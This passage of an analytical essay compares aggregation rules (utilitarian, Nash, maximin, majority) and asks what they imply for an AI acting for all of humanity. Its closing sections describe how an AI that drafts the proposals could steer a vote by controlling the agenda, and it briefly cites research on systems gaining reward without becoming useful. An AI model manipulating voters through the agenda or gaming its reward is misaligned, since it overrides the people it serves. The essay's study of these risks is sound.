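| Number of people | Nash: largest possible loss | Maximin: largest possible loss |
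|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 100 | 81% | 96.1% |
| 10,000 | 98.0% | 99.96% |

These are worst-case limits on how much of the sum a decision-maker could lose. For an actual feasible set, the loss may be much smaller or zero. The limits are reassuringly low for two people, but for eight billion both are above 99.99%, so they allow a loss of almost the whole sum.

The proof for the Nash rule relies on the fact that when one moves from the Nash outcome to any other feasible outcome, people's percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. This means the whole feasible set lies on one side of a plane that touches it at the Nash outcome. The proof then replaces the set with the largest one that lies on the same side of the plane and gives nobody more than 1. This leaves the Nash outcome unchanged and cannot lower the largest sum, so any limit on the loss in the larger set also holds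 in the original.

In the larger set, the problem is to divide a budget among people who each have a price per point of utility. The Nash rule spends the same amount on everyone. The utilitarian rule raises the person with the lowest price to a utility of 1, then the person with the next lowest, until the budget runs out. When √n is a whole number, the gap between the two rules' total utilities is largest if √n people have a price of 1/√n and everyone else has a price of 1.

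With 100 people and a budget of 1, ten people have a price of 0.1 and ninety have a price of 1. The utilitarian rule spends the whole budget on the first ten, who get 1 each, for a sum of 10. The Nash rule spends a hundredth of the budget on each person, so the ten get 0.1 each and the ninety get 0.01 each. Their utilities add up to 1.9, which is 81% less than under the utilitarian rule.

A communications network with ten links in a row, each able to carry one unit of traffic, can produce exactly these numbers. Ten users each need a different link, and ninety need all ten links at once. Every unit sent by one of the ninety displaces one unit from each of the ten single-link users. A follow-up paper by the same researchers, *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012), uses networks of this kind to argue that near-worst cases can arise in realistic settings. For maximin, the worst network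 has about equal numbers of the two kinds of user. With fifty of each and fifty links, the utilitarian total is 50, while maximin gives everyone 1/51, for a total just under 2.

Even so, real cases may be much less extreme. The 2012 paper includes a case study of four airlines that operate about 4,000 flights a day at 54 airports. When bad weather reduces capacity, the US Federal Aviation Administration allocates landing and take-off slots according to the original schedule. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis measured an airline's utility as the minutes of delay that a new plan would save compared with this practice. On two days of severe weather, the plan with the largest total saving reduced total delay by about 10%, but some airlines gained nothing from it. The maximin plan gave all four almost the same saving, with a relatively small reduction in the total. In theory, with four parties,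 the Nash rule can lose up to 25% of the largest possible total, and maximin up to 36%.

That case is reassuring about four similar companies, but an AI acting for billions of people would have a very different set of feasible outcomes. The case also shows why a planner might accept some loss of efficiency. In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas and colleagues note that most proposals to minimize total delay have never been implemented, ostensibly because some airlines could lose out.

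### When people's best possible outcomes are unequal

The example of A, B and C does not satisfy the first assumption, because A could get up to 1,000 points while B and C could get at most 100. If all three had the same maximum, the Nash rule would lose at most 18% of the largest sum, instead of the 60% it loses in the example.

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) extends the theorems to unequal maximums. Its limits are exact, meaning that some feasible set reaches each one. For maximums of 1,000, 100 and 100, the limit is 60%, so no feasible set with these maximums is worse for the Nash rule than this example. Across all maximums, the limit for n people is 1 − 1/n, and the loss approaches it when one person's maximum is far larger than everyone else's. With nine people, the limit rises from 44% when the maximums are equal to 89% as one person's maximum grows relative to the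 others'. The paper also improves on the 2011 result for the Nash rule when √n is not a whole number. For two people, it lowers the limit from 8.6% to 6.7%. The figures in the table for 100 and 10,000 people are already exact.

The version of maximin in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* gives each person the same share of their own maximum. In the example, each person would get a third of theirs, the same outcome as under the Nash rule. The limit of 1 − 1/n therefore does not apply to ordinary maximin, which equalizes the utilities themselves. Ordinary maximin loses 86% of the sum with only three people, and the loss approaches 100% as A's conversion rate rises.

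### How far the worst-off person can fall

The price of fairness measures all losses by the utilitarian standard. A supporter of maximin would want to know how much the other rules can cost the worst-off person. Bertsimas and colleagues answer both questions for every value of α, again assuming equal maximums. The largest share of the sum that a rule can lose is

1 − min over x from 1 to n of [x^(1+1/α) + n − x] / [x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x]

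which approaches 1 as n grows. The share that the rule is sure to keep shrinks roughly as n^(−α/(α+1)). For α = 1 that is 1/√n, and for maximin it is 1/n. In the other direction, the share of the highest possible minimum that the rule is sure to keep shrinks roughly as n^(−1/α). With 100 people, the formulas give these worst cases:

| α | Largest loss of the sum | Largest loss for the worst-off person |
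|---|---|---|
| ½ | 64% | 99.98% |
| 1 (Nash) | 81% | 98% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| ∞ (maximin) | 96% | 0% |

The two columns describe different feasible sets. The Nash rule loses 81% of the sum when ten people are easy to help and ninety are hard to help. Its result for the worst-off person is poorest when ninety-nine are easy to help and one is hard to help. Suppose there is 1 unit of resources, and giving someone one point takes 0.01 units for each of the ninety-nine and 1 unit for the last person. The Nash rule gives the ninety-nine their maximum of 1 point each and the last person 0.01. Maximin gives everyone about 0.5, so the last person gets about fifty times as much as under the Nash rule, and everyone else gets about half as much.

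In this second case, the Nash rule selects the same outcome as the utilitarian rule, and an optimizer following it would leave one person with almost nothing, even though the rule is usually considered a compromise between the sum and the minimum. Moderate values of α avoid severe losses in both columns only when there are few parties. With four parties, α = 2 limits both losses to about 30%, and the 2012 paper suggests this value as a way to balance them. With 100 parties, every row has at least one loss above 80%.

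The theorems show that the argument's third premise could hold for large groups, since the best option under one reasonable rule can be nearly worthless under another. They don't show that this is likely, which would require knowing how the two rules' scores are related across the options an optimizer would find.

### Two ways for scores to diverge

In the mild case, the scores have the relationship that Lewis described. Suppose two rules each score a million options, and the scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. If scores are measured in standard deviations above the average option, the best option by the first rule will typically score about 4.9. The same option will score about 4.4 on average by the second rule (0.9 × 4.9), whose own highest-scoring option would score about 4.9. Following the first rule when the second is right therefore still achieves 90%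 of the possible improvement over an average option.

Adding more options doesn't change this percentage. With a billion options, the best one scores about 6.1 by the rule that selected it and about 5.5 by the other rule. In the geometric version of the argument in *Why the tails come apart*, the shortfall also grows in proportion to how extreme the scores are. As the search widens, using the wrong rule leads to a larger shortfall in absolute terms, but the option it selects also keeps getting better by the right rule.

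This holds even though the correlation weakens among the best options. Among the top one in a million by the first rule, it falls from 0.9 to about 0.36. These options' scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.19 by the first rule but 0.47 by the second, compared with 1 for both across all options, so most of the remaining variation in the second score is unrelated to the first. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that when scores are normally distributed, the correlation eventually falls to zero while the expected score on the true goal rises without limit, a case it calls "benign". A disaster therefore requires the expected score by the second rule to stop rising or fall, not just a loss of correlation among extreme options.

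Researchers studying Goodhart's law have identified conditions in which that happens. They usually model a proxy as the sum of the true goal and a discrepancy, and study how the goal changes as they select for ever higher values of the proxy. The result depends on the discrepancy's tail, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. A normal distribution has a light tail because very large values become rare very quickly. Wealth and city sizes have heavy tails, with a few values much larger than the rest.

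*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post, separates the mild effect that Lewis described from a catastrophic one. One can optimize at full strength if the discrepancy is independent of the goal and has a light tail, but should not push too hard if the tail is heavy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that with a heavy tail, the highest values of the proxy come from enormous discrepancies, which swamp any contribution from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the discrepancy determines whether further optimization is useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find a similar division in training from human feedback. If the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, a system can earn very high reward without being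 any more useful than before training, even if developers penalize it for straying from its original behaviour.

None of this work is about aggregation rules, but we can treat one rule's score as the proxy and another's as the goal. Imagine a million options for three people, with each person's utility in each option drawn independently from a normal distribution. In the option with the largest sum, the worst-off person's utility is typically 2.0 standard deviations above average. In the option with the highest minimum, it is typically 2.4 standard deviations above average, and the sum is about 93% of the largest. In this mild case, using one rule in place of the other would do fairly little harm.

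Now suppose the utilities have a heavy tail, so that each is at least 1 and exceeds any number x with probability 1/x². Among a million options, the one with the largest sum will typically give one person about 2,000 points and the other two only 1 or 2 each. Its worst-off person gets about 1.2 points, hardly more than the 1.1 in an option picked at random. The option with the highest minimum gives everyone at least 10 points, but its sum is usually below 100, more than 95% less than the largest sum. Each rule's best option is close to worthless by the other's standard, as the argument's third premise requires.

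When utilities have a light tail, a very large sum most likely comes from all three people doing well, whereas with a heavy tail it most likely comes from one person doing extremely well, as A does in the first example. A ceiling on each person's utility would remove the heavy tail, and diminishing returns would make it lighter. Suppose the numbers in the heavy-tailed example were amounts of a resource, and utility rose with their logarithm. The option with the largest sum would then give the worst-off person about 1.1 points out of a possible 2.4, compared with less than 0.2 in a random option.

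## How the scale used to compare people's welfare changes the outcome

All of these examples assume that a point of utility means the same for everyone, and a great deal depends on that assumption. In the example with diminishing returns, A got 10 times the square root of the units received, while B and C got just the square root. Suppose the decision-maker concludes that ten of A's points are worth only one of anybody else's, or that it takes a hundred, and rescales A's utility to match. A still prefers more units to fewer and still ranks every gamble in the same way. But the number of units that A receives, out of 100, changes:

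| A's utility from x units | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10√x | 98 | 33 | 0.5 |
| √x | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| √x / 10 | 0.5 | 33 | 98 |

All three rules agree in the middle row, and by the bottom row the utilitarian and maximin rules have swapped outcomes. "Utilitarian" and "maximin" each cover many rules, one for every way of putting people's welfare on a common scale. Two utilitarians who use different scales can disagree about the best outcome as much as a utilitarian and a supporter of maximin who use the same scale.

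### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

Economists usually use gambles to measure the strength of a person's preferences. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (Sevilla, 2009) describes the procedure for a man called John. His best option counts as 1 and his worst as 0. The utility of any option in between is the probability p at which he is indifferent between getting that option for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of the best option and 1 − p of the worst.

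These numbers, which economists call von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, show whether one improvement matters twice as much to John as another. But the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the zero point and degree size on a thermometer. If u describes John's preferences, 3u + 7 describes them equally well, so his choices can't reveal whether an improvement matters more to him than another does to someone else.

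The economist John Harsanyi nevertheless used such utilities to argue for adding people's welfare together, in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his theorem for a fixed population with three assumptions:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
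2. The overall ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this a Pareto condition.

It follows that the overall ranking scores outcomes by a weighted sum

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

with every weight above zero. For two people, a graph of their expected utilities shows why. By the Pareto condition, two lotteries that give both people the same expected utilities are equally good overall, so only a lottery's position on the graph matters. Expected utility theory implies that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as either, which makes the contours of the overall ranking straight and parallel. The Pareto condition makes them slope downwards. But nothing in the assumptions determines how steeply they slope,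 and the slope is the ratio of the weights.

Maximin and the Nash rule violate the second assumption when applied to expected utilities. Suppose a prize worth one point can go to either of two people. Under both rules, giving the prize to either person scores 0, but tossing a coin for it scores above 0, because each person then expects half a point. In expected utility theory, a gamble between two equally good options can't be better than both of them. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it is fairer, and that the theory is wrong for social decisions.

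Someone who accepts all three assumptions still needs the weights. Harsanyi thought the weights could have an objective basis, given enough factual information about people. Greaves accepts that the theorem supports only a weighted form of utilitarianism, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi does not identify the weights.

This gap leaves almost all of the original question open in any single choice. If the feasible set is convex, every outcome from which nobody can gain without someone else losing has the largest weighted sum for some set of weights, apart from ties. In the square-root example, a weight of 1 on A's utility selects the utilitarian outcome, a weight of 1/10 the Nash outcome, and a weight of 1/100 the maximin outcome. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about an AI that would act for all of humanity,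 treats the theorem as a reason to leave out any separate term for equality. The rule may not need such a term, but the AI could still produce very equal or very unequal outcomes depending on the weights.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark made a different objection, that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility may not measure well-being. Suppose everyone is cautious, and the utility that represents each person's preferences over gambles is the square root of their well-being. Harsanyi's sum then adds square roots of well-being, which is the α = ½ rule, not the utilitarian one. Greaves replies that before decision theory, words like "well-being" had no precise scale, so the dispute is about what to call the sum. If so, utilitarians and people with a moderate aversion to inequality may sometimes be defending the same formula in different units. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) reaches a related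 result, that the most widely studied methods of combining expected-utility preferences are all plain sums that differ only in the unit they implicitly use.

### What each rule has to compare

A utilitarian needs to know whether a change helps A more than it hurts B, but not which of them is better off. A supporter of maximin needs to know who is worse off, but not by how much. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, expresses such requirements as changes to people's utility numbers that leave a rule's ranking the same:

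| Rule | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | adding a different constant to each person's utility, or multiplying everyone's by the same positive number |
| Maximin | any order-preserving change, if it is the same for everyone |
| Nash bargaining | multiplying each person's gains by a different positive number |
| Majority | any order-preserving change, even a different one for each person |

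Doubling one person's gains doubles the product of everyone's gains for every option, so the Nash rule's choice stays the same. Nash made this independence from scale one of the conditions that define his rule.

For the rules in between, the effect of the scale depends on α. In the first version of the hundred-unit example, where utility rises in proportion to the units received, suppose A gets r points of utility per unit and B gets one. The ratio of A's units to B's is then r^(1/α − 1). Doubling r doubles this ratio at α = ½, leaves it unchanged at α = 1 (the Nash rule), and divides it by √2 at α = 2. An error that overstates r therefore gives A too many units when α is below 1 and too few when α is above 1.

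Sen proved in 1970 that measuring preferences more finely, with utilities derived from gambles, is no more help than using rankings if the utilities can't be compared between people. Suppose there are three or more options, and a rule works for every combination of utilities, never overrides a unanimous preference, and ranks any two options using only people's utilities for those two. Without comparisons between people, the rule must make one person a dictator. Any method that builds a common scale from preferences alone must give up one of these conditions, usually the last, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

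### Scaling by each person's best and worst options

The simplest such method sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1:

sᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Economists call adding up these scores relative utilitarianism. Range voting works similarly, since each voter gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) lists several defences of this scaling. It makes the result independent of arbitrary units, and it resembles giving each person one vote. Without it, the sum favours the people whose utilities are magnified most.

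Range scaling removes the utility monster's advantage. In the square-root example, it gives each person a third of the units, as in the middle row of the table, even if A's original rate was a million. The three rules also no longer conflict. But a person's weight is now one divided by the distance between their best and worst options, so any new option that widens this distance reduces their weight.

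Suppose two people have four options, and each person's utilities run from 0 to 10. The last two columns show what happens to the scaled sums if the decision-maker discovers an option that is wonderful for the second person, or one that is terrible:

| Option | Utilities | Scaled sum | With (1, 1,000) added | With (1, −1,000) added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8, 4 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.79 |
| Y | 5, 9 | 1.40 | 0.51 | 1.50 |
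| P | 10, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Q | 0, 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| New option | | | 1.10 | 0.10 |

At first Y beats X, because moving from X to Y loses the first person 3/10 of their range and gains the second person 5/10 of theirs. If we add an option worth 1,000 to the second person, the same gain is only 5/1,000 of their range, so X beats Y, even though neither person has changed their mind about X or Y. A much less extreme option would also reverse the ranking, as long as it is worth more than about 16.7 to the second person.

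If the decision-maker can carry out the wonderful option, it will, and the second person has little to complain about. The wonderful option does harm when the decision-maker sets the scale using everything it could ever do and then applies that scale to an ordinary choice between X and Y. The terrible option does harm even within a single decision. Nobody would choose it, but it shrinks the second person's weight so much that P wins, which is the first person's favourite and gives the second person nothing. An optimizer that discovered new ways to hurt someone would give less weight to that person's everyday preferences, which seems perverse.

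Ignoring options that are worse for everybody than some alternative can avoid the second problem. The measure in *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) takes its scale only from the options that remain. The terrible option would then drop out, because both people prefer X to it, but the wonderful option would still change how much weight each person gets.

Another response is to set the scale afresh for each decision. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call this the narrow approach and give two reasons to reject it. It can't allow a decision to matter more to one person than to another, so a householder's mild dislike of a new road would count as much as a neighbour's loss of a home. It can also produce cycles, because when there are only two options, everyone gives 1 to the one they prefer and 0 to the other.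 The scaled sum is then a majority vote, and majority votes between pairs of options can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a broad approach, which sets each person's scale by the expected range (or other measure of spread) over all the sets of options the decision-maker might face. The probabilities are those from before the decision-maker has learned anything, so discovering an option doesn't change anyone's scale. But someone has to supply those probabilities. The decision-maker would also have to know roughly where each option falls among all possible ones, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that it often won't.

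The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended a scale that doesn't depend on which options are feasible. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), he assigns 0 to the bottom and 1 to the top of a person's ranking of everything they have ever conceived of. He argues that if welfare is only the satisfaction of preferences, two people at the bottom of their rankings must be equally badly off, because neither has any preference satisfied. This argument makes range scaling the only correct method as long as people's utilities are bounded, and it doesn't appeal to fairness.

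Under Hausman's version, a person's weight would change when they gained new ideas, but not when they gained new abilities. People who are good at imagining bliss score lower on welfare, so an AI could lower someone's measured welfare just by describing a better life to them. Hausman takes such results as a reason to reject the view that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, Weintraub replies that Hausman's arguments for range scaling fail, and that his demand for ethically acceptable comparisons would also undermine other plausible accounts of the good.

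### Scaling by variance

Sen thought range scaling was arbitrary, because other methods are just as symmetrical. For example, one could set everybody's worst option to 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think some methods are better than others and judge them by whether they give everyone an equal say.

Their argument against range scaling concerns moral theories instead of people, but the formal problem is the same. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst possible outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range scaling treats one lie under the second theory as being as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the first, so by this method Sophie should tell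 the truth. Among people, the method would favour someone who rates every option as either acceptable or unacceptable over someone who rates most options somewhere between two rare extremes.

Some researchers recommend scaling each person's utilities to have the same variance across options, for two reasons. The first is geometric. If each option is an axis, a person's utilities are a point, and someone who is indifferent between all options lies on the line where every coordinate is equal. Such a person has no influence on the decision, so distance from the line can serve as a measure of influence. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalizing variance equalizes influence by this measure. Other definitions of distance favour other methods, including range scaling, so this argument isn't decisive. The second reason concerns voting power. Variance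 scaling is the only method under which a tiny increase in a person's weight would raise that person's expected scaled utility by the same amount for everyone.

In the X and Y example, variance scaling weakens the effect of rare extreme options. Suppose ordinary options spread both people's utilities evenly between 0 and 10, and a few extreme options are worth 1,000 to the second person. Y still beats X if one option in a million is extreme, but X beats Y if more than about one in 67,000 is. A strong optimizer might well find options rarer than that.

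The result also depends on how one counts options. Splitting a plan into a thousand nearly identical versions changes the variance of each person's utilities across the options, but not the range. One of the tests of a good method in *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* is that such splitting doesn't affect the result.

The choice of scale also affects work on AI. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's values as a list of weights on criteria. One method in the paper scales each list so that the squares of its weights add up to 1, then averages the lists. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about the first of two criteria and another cares about both equally. The averaged list makes the first criterion 2.4 times as important as the second. If the weights themselves added up to 1 in each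 list, the first criterion would be three times as important.

### Evidence from outside preferences

Sevilla argues that any scale built only from choices leaves out essential information about people's welfare. If he and John each have their best option, but Sevilla is happy and John is depressed, range scaling treats them as equally well off, and would have to even if we could read both their minds. Sevilla would instead compare people's evaluative attitudes, meaning how positively or negatively they regard their lives, by finding the brain states that correspond to them. *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* describes another possible unit, the smallest difference a person can notice, but doesn't recommend it. The paper concludes only that weighted utilitarianism is not meaningless.

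With this kind of scale, adding new options would not change people's weights. But the scale could also bring back the utility monster. If brain scans showed that A really gains ten times as much as B or C, the top row of the first table would be correct, and a utilitarian would have to give A 98 of the 100 units.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the scale is for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three aims: to describe how much people really gain, to limit the influence of people with very strong preferences even if they really gain more, or to provide a fair convention because there is no fact about how much people gain. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on the first aim, but it is a much better argument for the other two.

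### Partial comparability

In 1970, Sen proposed comparing people's welfare roughly. His example was Nero enjoying the burning of Rome. We can say that the Romans' total welfare fell without knowing the exact exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and everyone else's suffering, because it fell at any plausible rate. Sen suggested using a range of exchange rates and ranking one option above another only if its weighted sum of welfare is higher at every rate in the range.

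In the X and Y example, if one of the second person's points is worth w of the first person's, Y has the larger sum whenever 5w is more than 3, or w is above 0.6. Someone who is sure that w lies between 0.7 and 1.5 can therefore choose Y, while someone who thinks w might be 0.5 has to leave the two unranked. The wonderful and terrible options make no difference, as long as the range for w isn't based on people's best and worst options.

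A rough estimate of A's rate is also enough to tell the rules apart in the square-root example. If the rate is between 5 and 20, the utilitarian rule gives A between 93 and 99.5 units, while maximin gives A at most 2. If the utilitarian rule is applied with an assumed rate of 10, total utility falls short of its maximum by about 1% when the true rate is 5, 31% when it is 1, and 79% when it is 0.1. A small error does more damage under maximin. If the true rate is 5 instead of 10, A gets too few units and ends up with only half the utility that the worst-off person could have had.

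## Majority rule when one party controls the options

Majority rule avoids the problem of scale because it counts only which of two options each person prefers. Nobody's weight changes when someone discovers a wonderful or a terrible option. Adding options affects majority rule differently depending on whether the options lie on one line.

### Options on one line

If the options lie along a single line, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, the median voter's favourite wins. The economist Duncan Black proved this median voter theorem in 1948. Suppose five people are choosing the size of a public project on a scale from 0 to 100, and their favourites are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90. Three possible compromises are the median, the mean and the midpoint between the two extremes. The last column shows what happens if the scale grows to 1,000 and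 the fifth person's favourite moves to 900.

| Compromise | Which rule selects it | Result | With the longer scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Majority rule | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | Utilitarian, if utility falls with the square of the distance | 20 | 182 |
| Midpoint | Maximin, if utility falls equally with distance for everyone | 45.5 | 450.5 |

The median doesn't move, because under the theorem only which side of it each favourite is on matters. The four people with moderate favourites could already get what they wanted, so the longer scale gives them no reason to change their minds. On a single line, majority rule can therefore be the steadiest of the rules under strong optimization, but only if most favourites are moderate. If three of the five had wanted as much as possible of something, the median would have risen with the scale from 100 to 1,000.

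### Options that differ in several ways

The theorem holds for options on a line but not for options on a plane, such as budgets for both schools and hospitals. Suppose an odd number of people have different favourite points, and each prefers points nearer to their own. The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that such a group rarely has an unbeatable point, meaning one that no other point would defeat in a majority vote. An unbeatable point has to be one person's favourite, and the other people have to form pairs whose favourites lie on a straight line through it, on opposite sides, as Palfrey (2014) explains in *Experiments in Political Economy*. Five people with favourites at the centre and corners of a square meet this condition. If one of the corner favourites moves slightly off its diagonal, then for every point on the plane, a majority prefers some other point.

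Majority preferences then form cycles, which can extend across the whole set of options. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved this for preferences based on distance. Whoever orders the votes can therefore lead the majority from almost any option to almost any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he extended the result to a much wider class of preferences and pointed out that the sequence of votes can end at an option worse for everybody than some alternative.

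The division of 100 units among A, B and C shows how. Suppose they start with a nearly equal split and vote for whichever option gives them more units:

| Vote | A | B | C | In favour | Units wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34 | 33 | 33 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 | B and C | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 51 | 0 | A and B | 48 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | A and C | 97 |
| 4 | 97 | 1 | 2 | Everyone | 0 |

The outcome depends on who writes the proposals and when the voting stops. After the third vote, all three are far worse off than at the start, and the fourth vote is unanimous only because the first three have left everyone with almost nothing. B and C would then vote to return to the nearly equal split, which would complete the cycle. If the fourth proposal had instead given A 3 units, B 1 and C 96, it would also have passed unanimously.

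### The power to draft proposals

A, B and C voted without looking ahead. Foresight helps voters if the agenda-setter has to announce the whole sequence of proposals in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who can instead choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. It calls a decision manipulable if, for every outcome except the setter's favourite, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. With enough rounds of voting, the setter is sure to get their favourite outcome from any starting point exactly when the decision is manipulable, even though every voter foresees what will happen. Dividing a fixed sum is manipulable, and so are almost all choices in the standard spatial model with three or more dimensions.

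Suppose a fourth party, D, drafts the proposals and wants the units for itself. A, B and C start with 33 each and D with 1. There are three rounds, and D plans these proposals:

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 32 |
| 2 | 35 | 0 | 1 | 64 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 97 |

B and C accept the first proposal even though they can foresee where the proposals lead. If they reject it, D still has two rounds, which are enough to reach the outcome in the second row. If they accept it, D can reach the outcome in the third row, which gives B and C one more unit each than the second. The same comparison leads them to accept the other two proposals.

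A binding pact between any two voters to reject every proposal would protect all three, but the model doesn't allow such pacts. It also assumes a deadline. Ali and colleagues note that the setter had much less power in earlier models where negotiations could continue forever, and they conclude that a setter would benefit from inventing a deadline.

Control over proposals matters even when the options lie on a single line. Suppose the median voter's favourite budget is 50 and rejecting a proposal would leave no budget. A setter who can make only one offer can get a budget of almost 100 accepted, because the median voter slightly prefers 99 to nothing.

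A powerful AI that drafts the options would be in the setter's position. People can't compare a million plans, so they would vote on the few that the AI offered, and an AI that had learned their preferences could predict the votes. Even without a selfish aim like D's, an AI that kept replacing the current plan with any plan that a majority preferred could move from the equal split to 2, 0 and 1 without anybody intending it. Ali and colleagues' model is about legislatures, and real legislators can also amend bills or replace the chair. People voting on an AI's plans would have similar protection only if they could propose their own plans and had enough time and information to do it well.

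### Small gains and large losses

Even an honest vote on a single proposal can do great harm. A proposal that gives 51 people one point each passes whether it takes a hundred, a thousand or a million points from each of the other 49. The loss a majority can impose therefore grows with the worst harm the decision-maker can do to a person. Computer scientists use the term "distortion" for the worst-case loss of welfare when a rule lacks information about how much each person gains or loses.

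Being in the majority gives little protection if there are many votes. Imagine 100 people in a circle voting on 100 proposals. Each proposal gives one point to each of 51 neighbours and takes a thousand points from each of the other 49, and the group of 51 shifts one place around the circle from one proposal to the next. If people judge each proposal by itself, every one passes. By the end, each person has gained a point 51 times and lost a thousand points 49 times, so everyone is 48,949 points worse off.

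A majority can also get its way in a system that takes no votes. Researchers on the Moral Machine project proposed describing each person's values as a list of weights on features of a driverless-car dilemma, such as the number and age of the people at risk. The car would then follow the average of everyone's weights. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse this method for a population of two groups, each with uniform values. They treat each group's weights as an arrow of fixed length, so the angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree.

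The minority wins less than its share of the disputes even if everyone is honest. In this model, a minority of 30% wins about 30% of the disputes when the arrows are 30 degrees apart, 26% at 90 degrees and only 13% at 150 degrees. If the groups exaggerate, the majority can answer whatever the minority reports with weights that make the average exactly what the majority wants, so it wins every dispute when the two groups' strategies reach a stable point. If the groups are nearly equal in size and nearly opposite in their values, there may be no stable point.

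Real groups are less uniform than this, and Feffer and colleagues did not test whether people would exaggerate in practice. But their result undermines the assumption that averaging people's values produces a compromise. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following the values of one person picked at random gives the minority its proportional share without rewarding lies, but it leaves a great deal to chance, which seems hard to accept in a momentous decision.

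### Committees in the laboratory

Real committees make less erratic choices than one might expect from McKelvey's theorem. Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott reported the classic experiments in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978). Each of 65 five-person committees had to choose a point on a blackboard grid. The chosen point determined how much money each member received, and the amounts differed between members. A committee started from a point that paid everyone badly. Anyone could propose another point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it, and the session ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

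In 50 of the committees, the payments made one point unbeatable. The outcomes tended to be near that point, though few were exactly on it (three of ten in one set of committees and seven of forty in another). For the remaining committees, Fiorina and Plott shifted one member's favourite point slightly, so that no point was unbeatable. The outcomes still clustered in much the same way, and they varied less than half as much as those of the committees that had an unbeatable point but played for low stakes. Palfrey reports that Plott later found similar results in committees of 23 to 45 people.

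One explanation is that people don't treat a bare majority as sufficient. The political scientists Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller gave three-person committees a set of options in which one was unbeatable and another paid everyone reasonably well. The committees chose the fair option eight times out of ten. Other researchers think people ignore small gains, which could explain the same results without any concern for fairness. Either way, the size of people's gains and losses affected the outcome, although majority rule takes no account of it. *Experiments on the Core* (1981) similarly concludes that the existence of an unbeatable option does not determine what a committee will choose. Choices may also cluster less closely around the unbeatable option as committees gain experience. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), committees that made repeated decisions chose options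 further from it over time.

Experiments on agenda control are less comforting. Michael Levine and Plott belonged to a flying club that asked them to devise an orderly procedure for voting on a new fleet of aircraft. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) describes how they used what they knew of the other members' preferences to design a sequence of votes that would lead to the fleet they wanted. The club chose that fleet, although another option would have beaten every alternative head to head.

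In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Plott and Levine then tried the method in the laboratory with 21 voters and five options, one of which would have beaten each of the others. The first vote might be between keeping the first two options and keeping the last three, so voters had to guess what would happen later. Some voted for the group containing their favourite, some avoided the group containing their least favourite, and some compared averages. Plott and Levine estimated how common each habit was and designed agendas to exploit them. They predicted the winner correctly for all but one agenda. The committee that used that agenda was the only one allowed to take a straw poll on the later votes, and it chose the option that would have beaten all the others.

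The voters in these experiments knew only their own preferences, while the designers knew roughly what everyone wanted. An AI that had learned the preferences of millions of people would have the same advantage over them on a much larger scale. The straw poll suggests that letting voters see one another's preferences before they start would be an easy defence.

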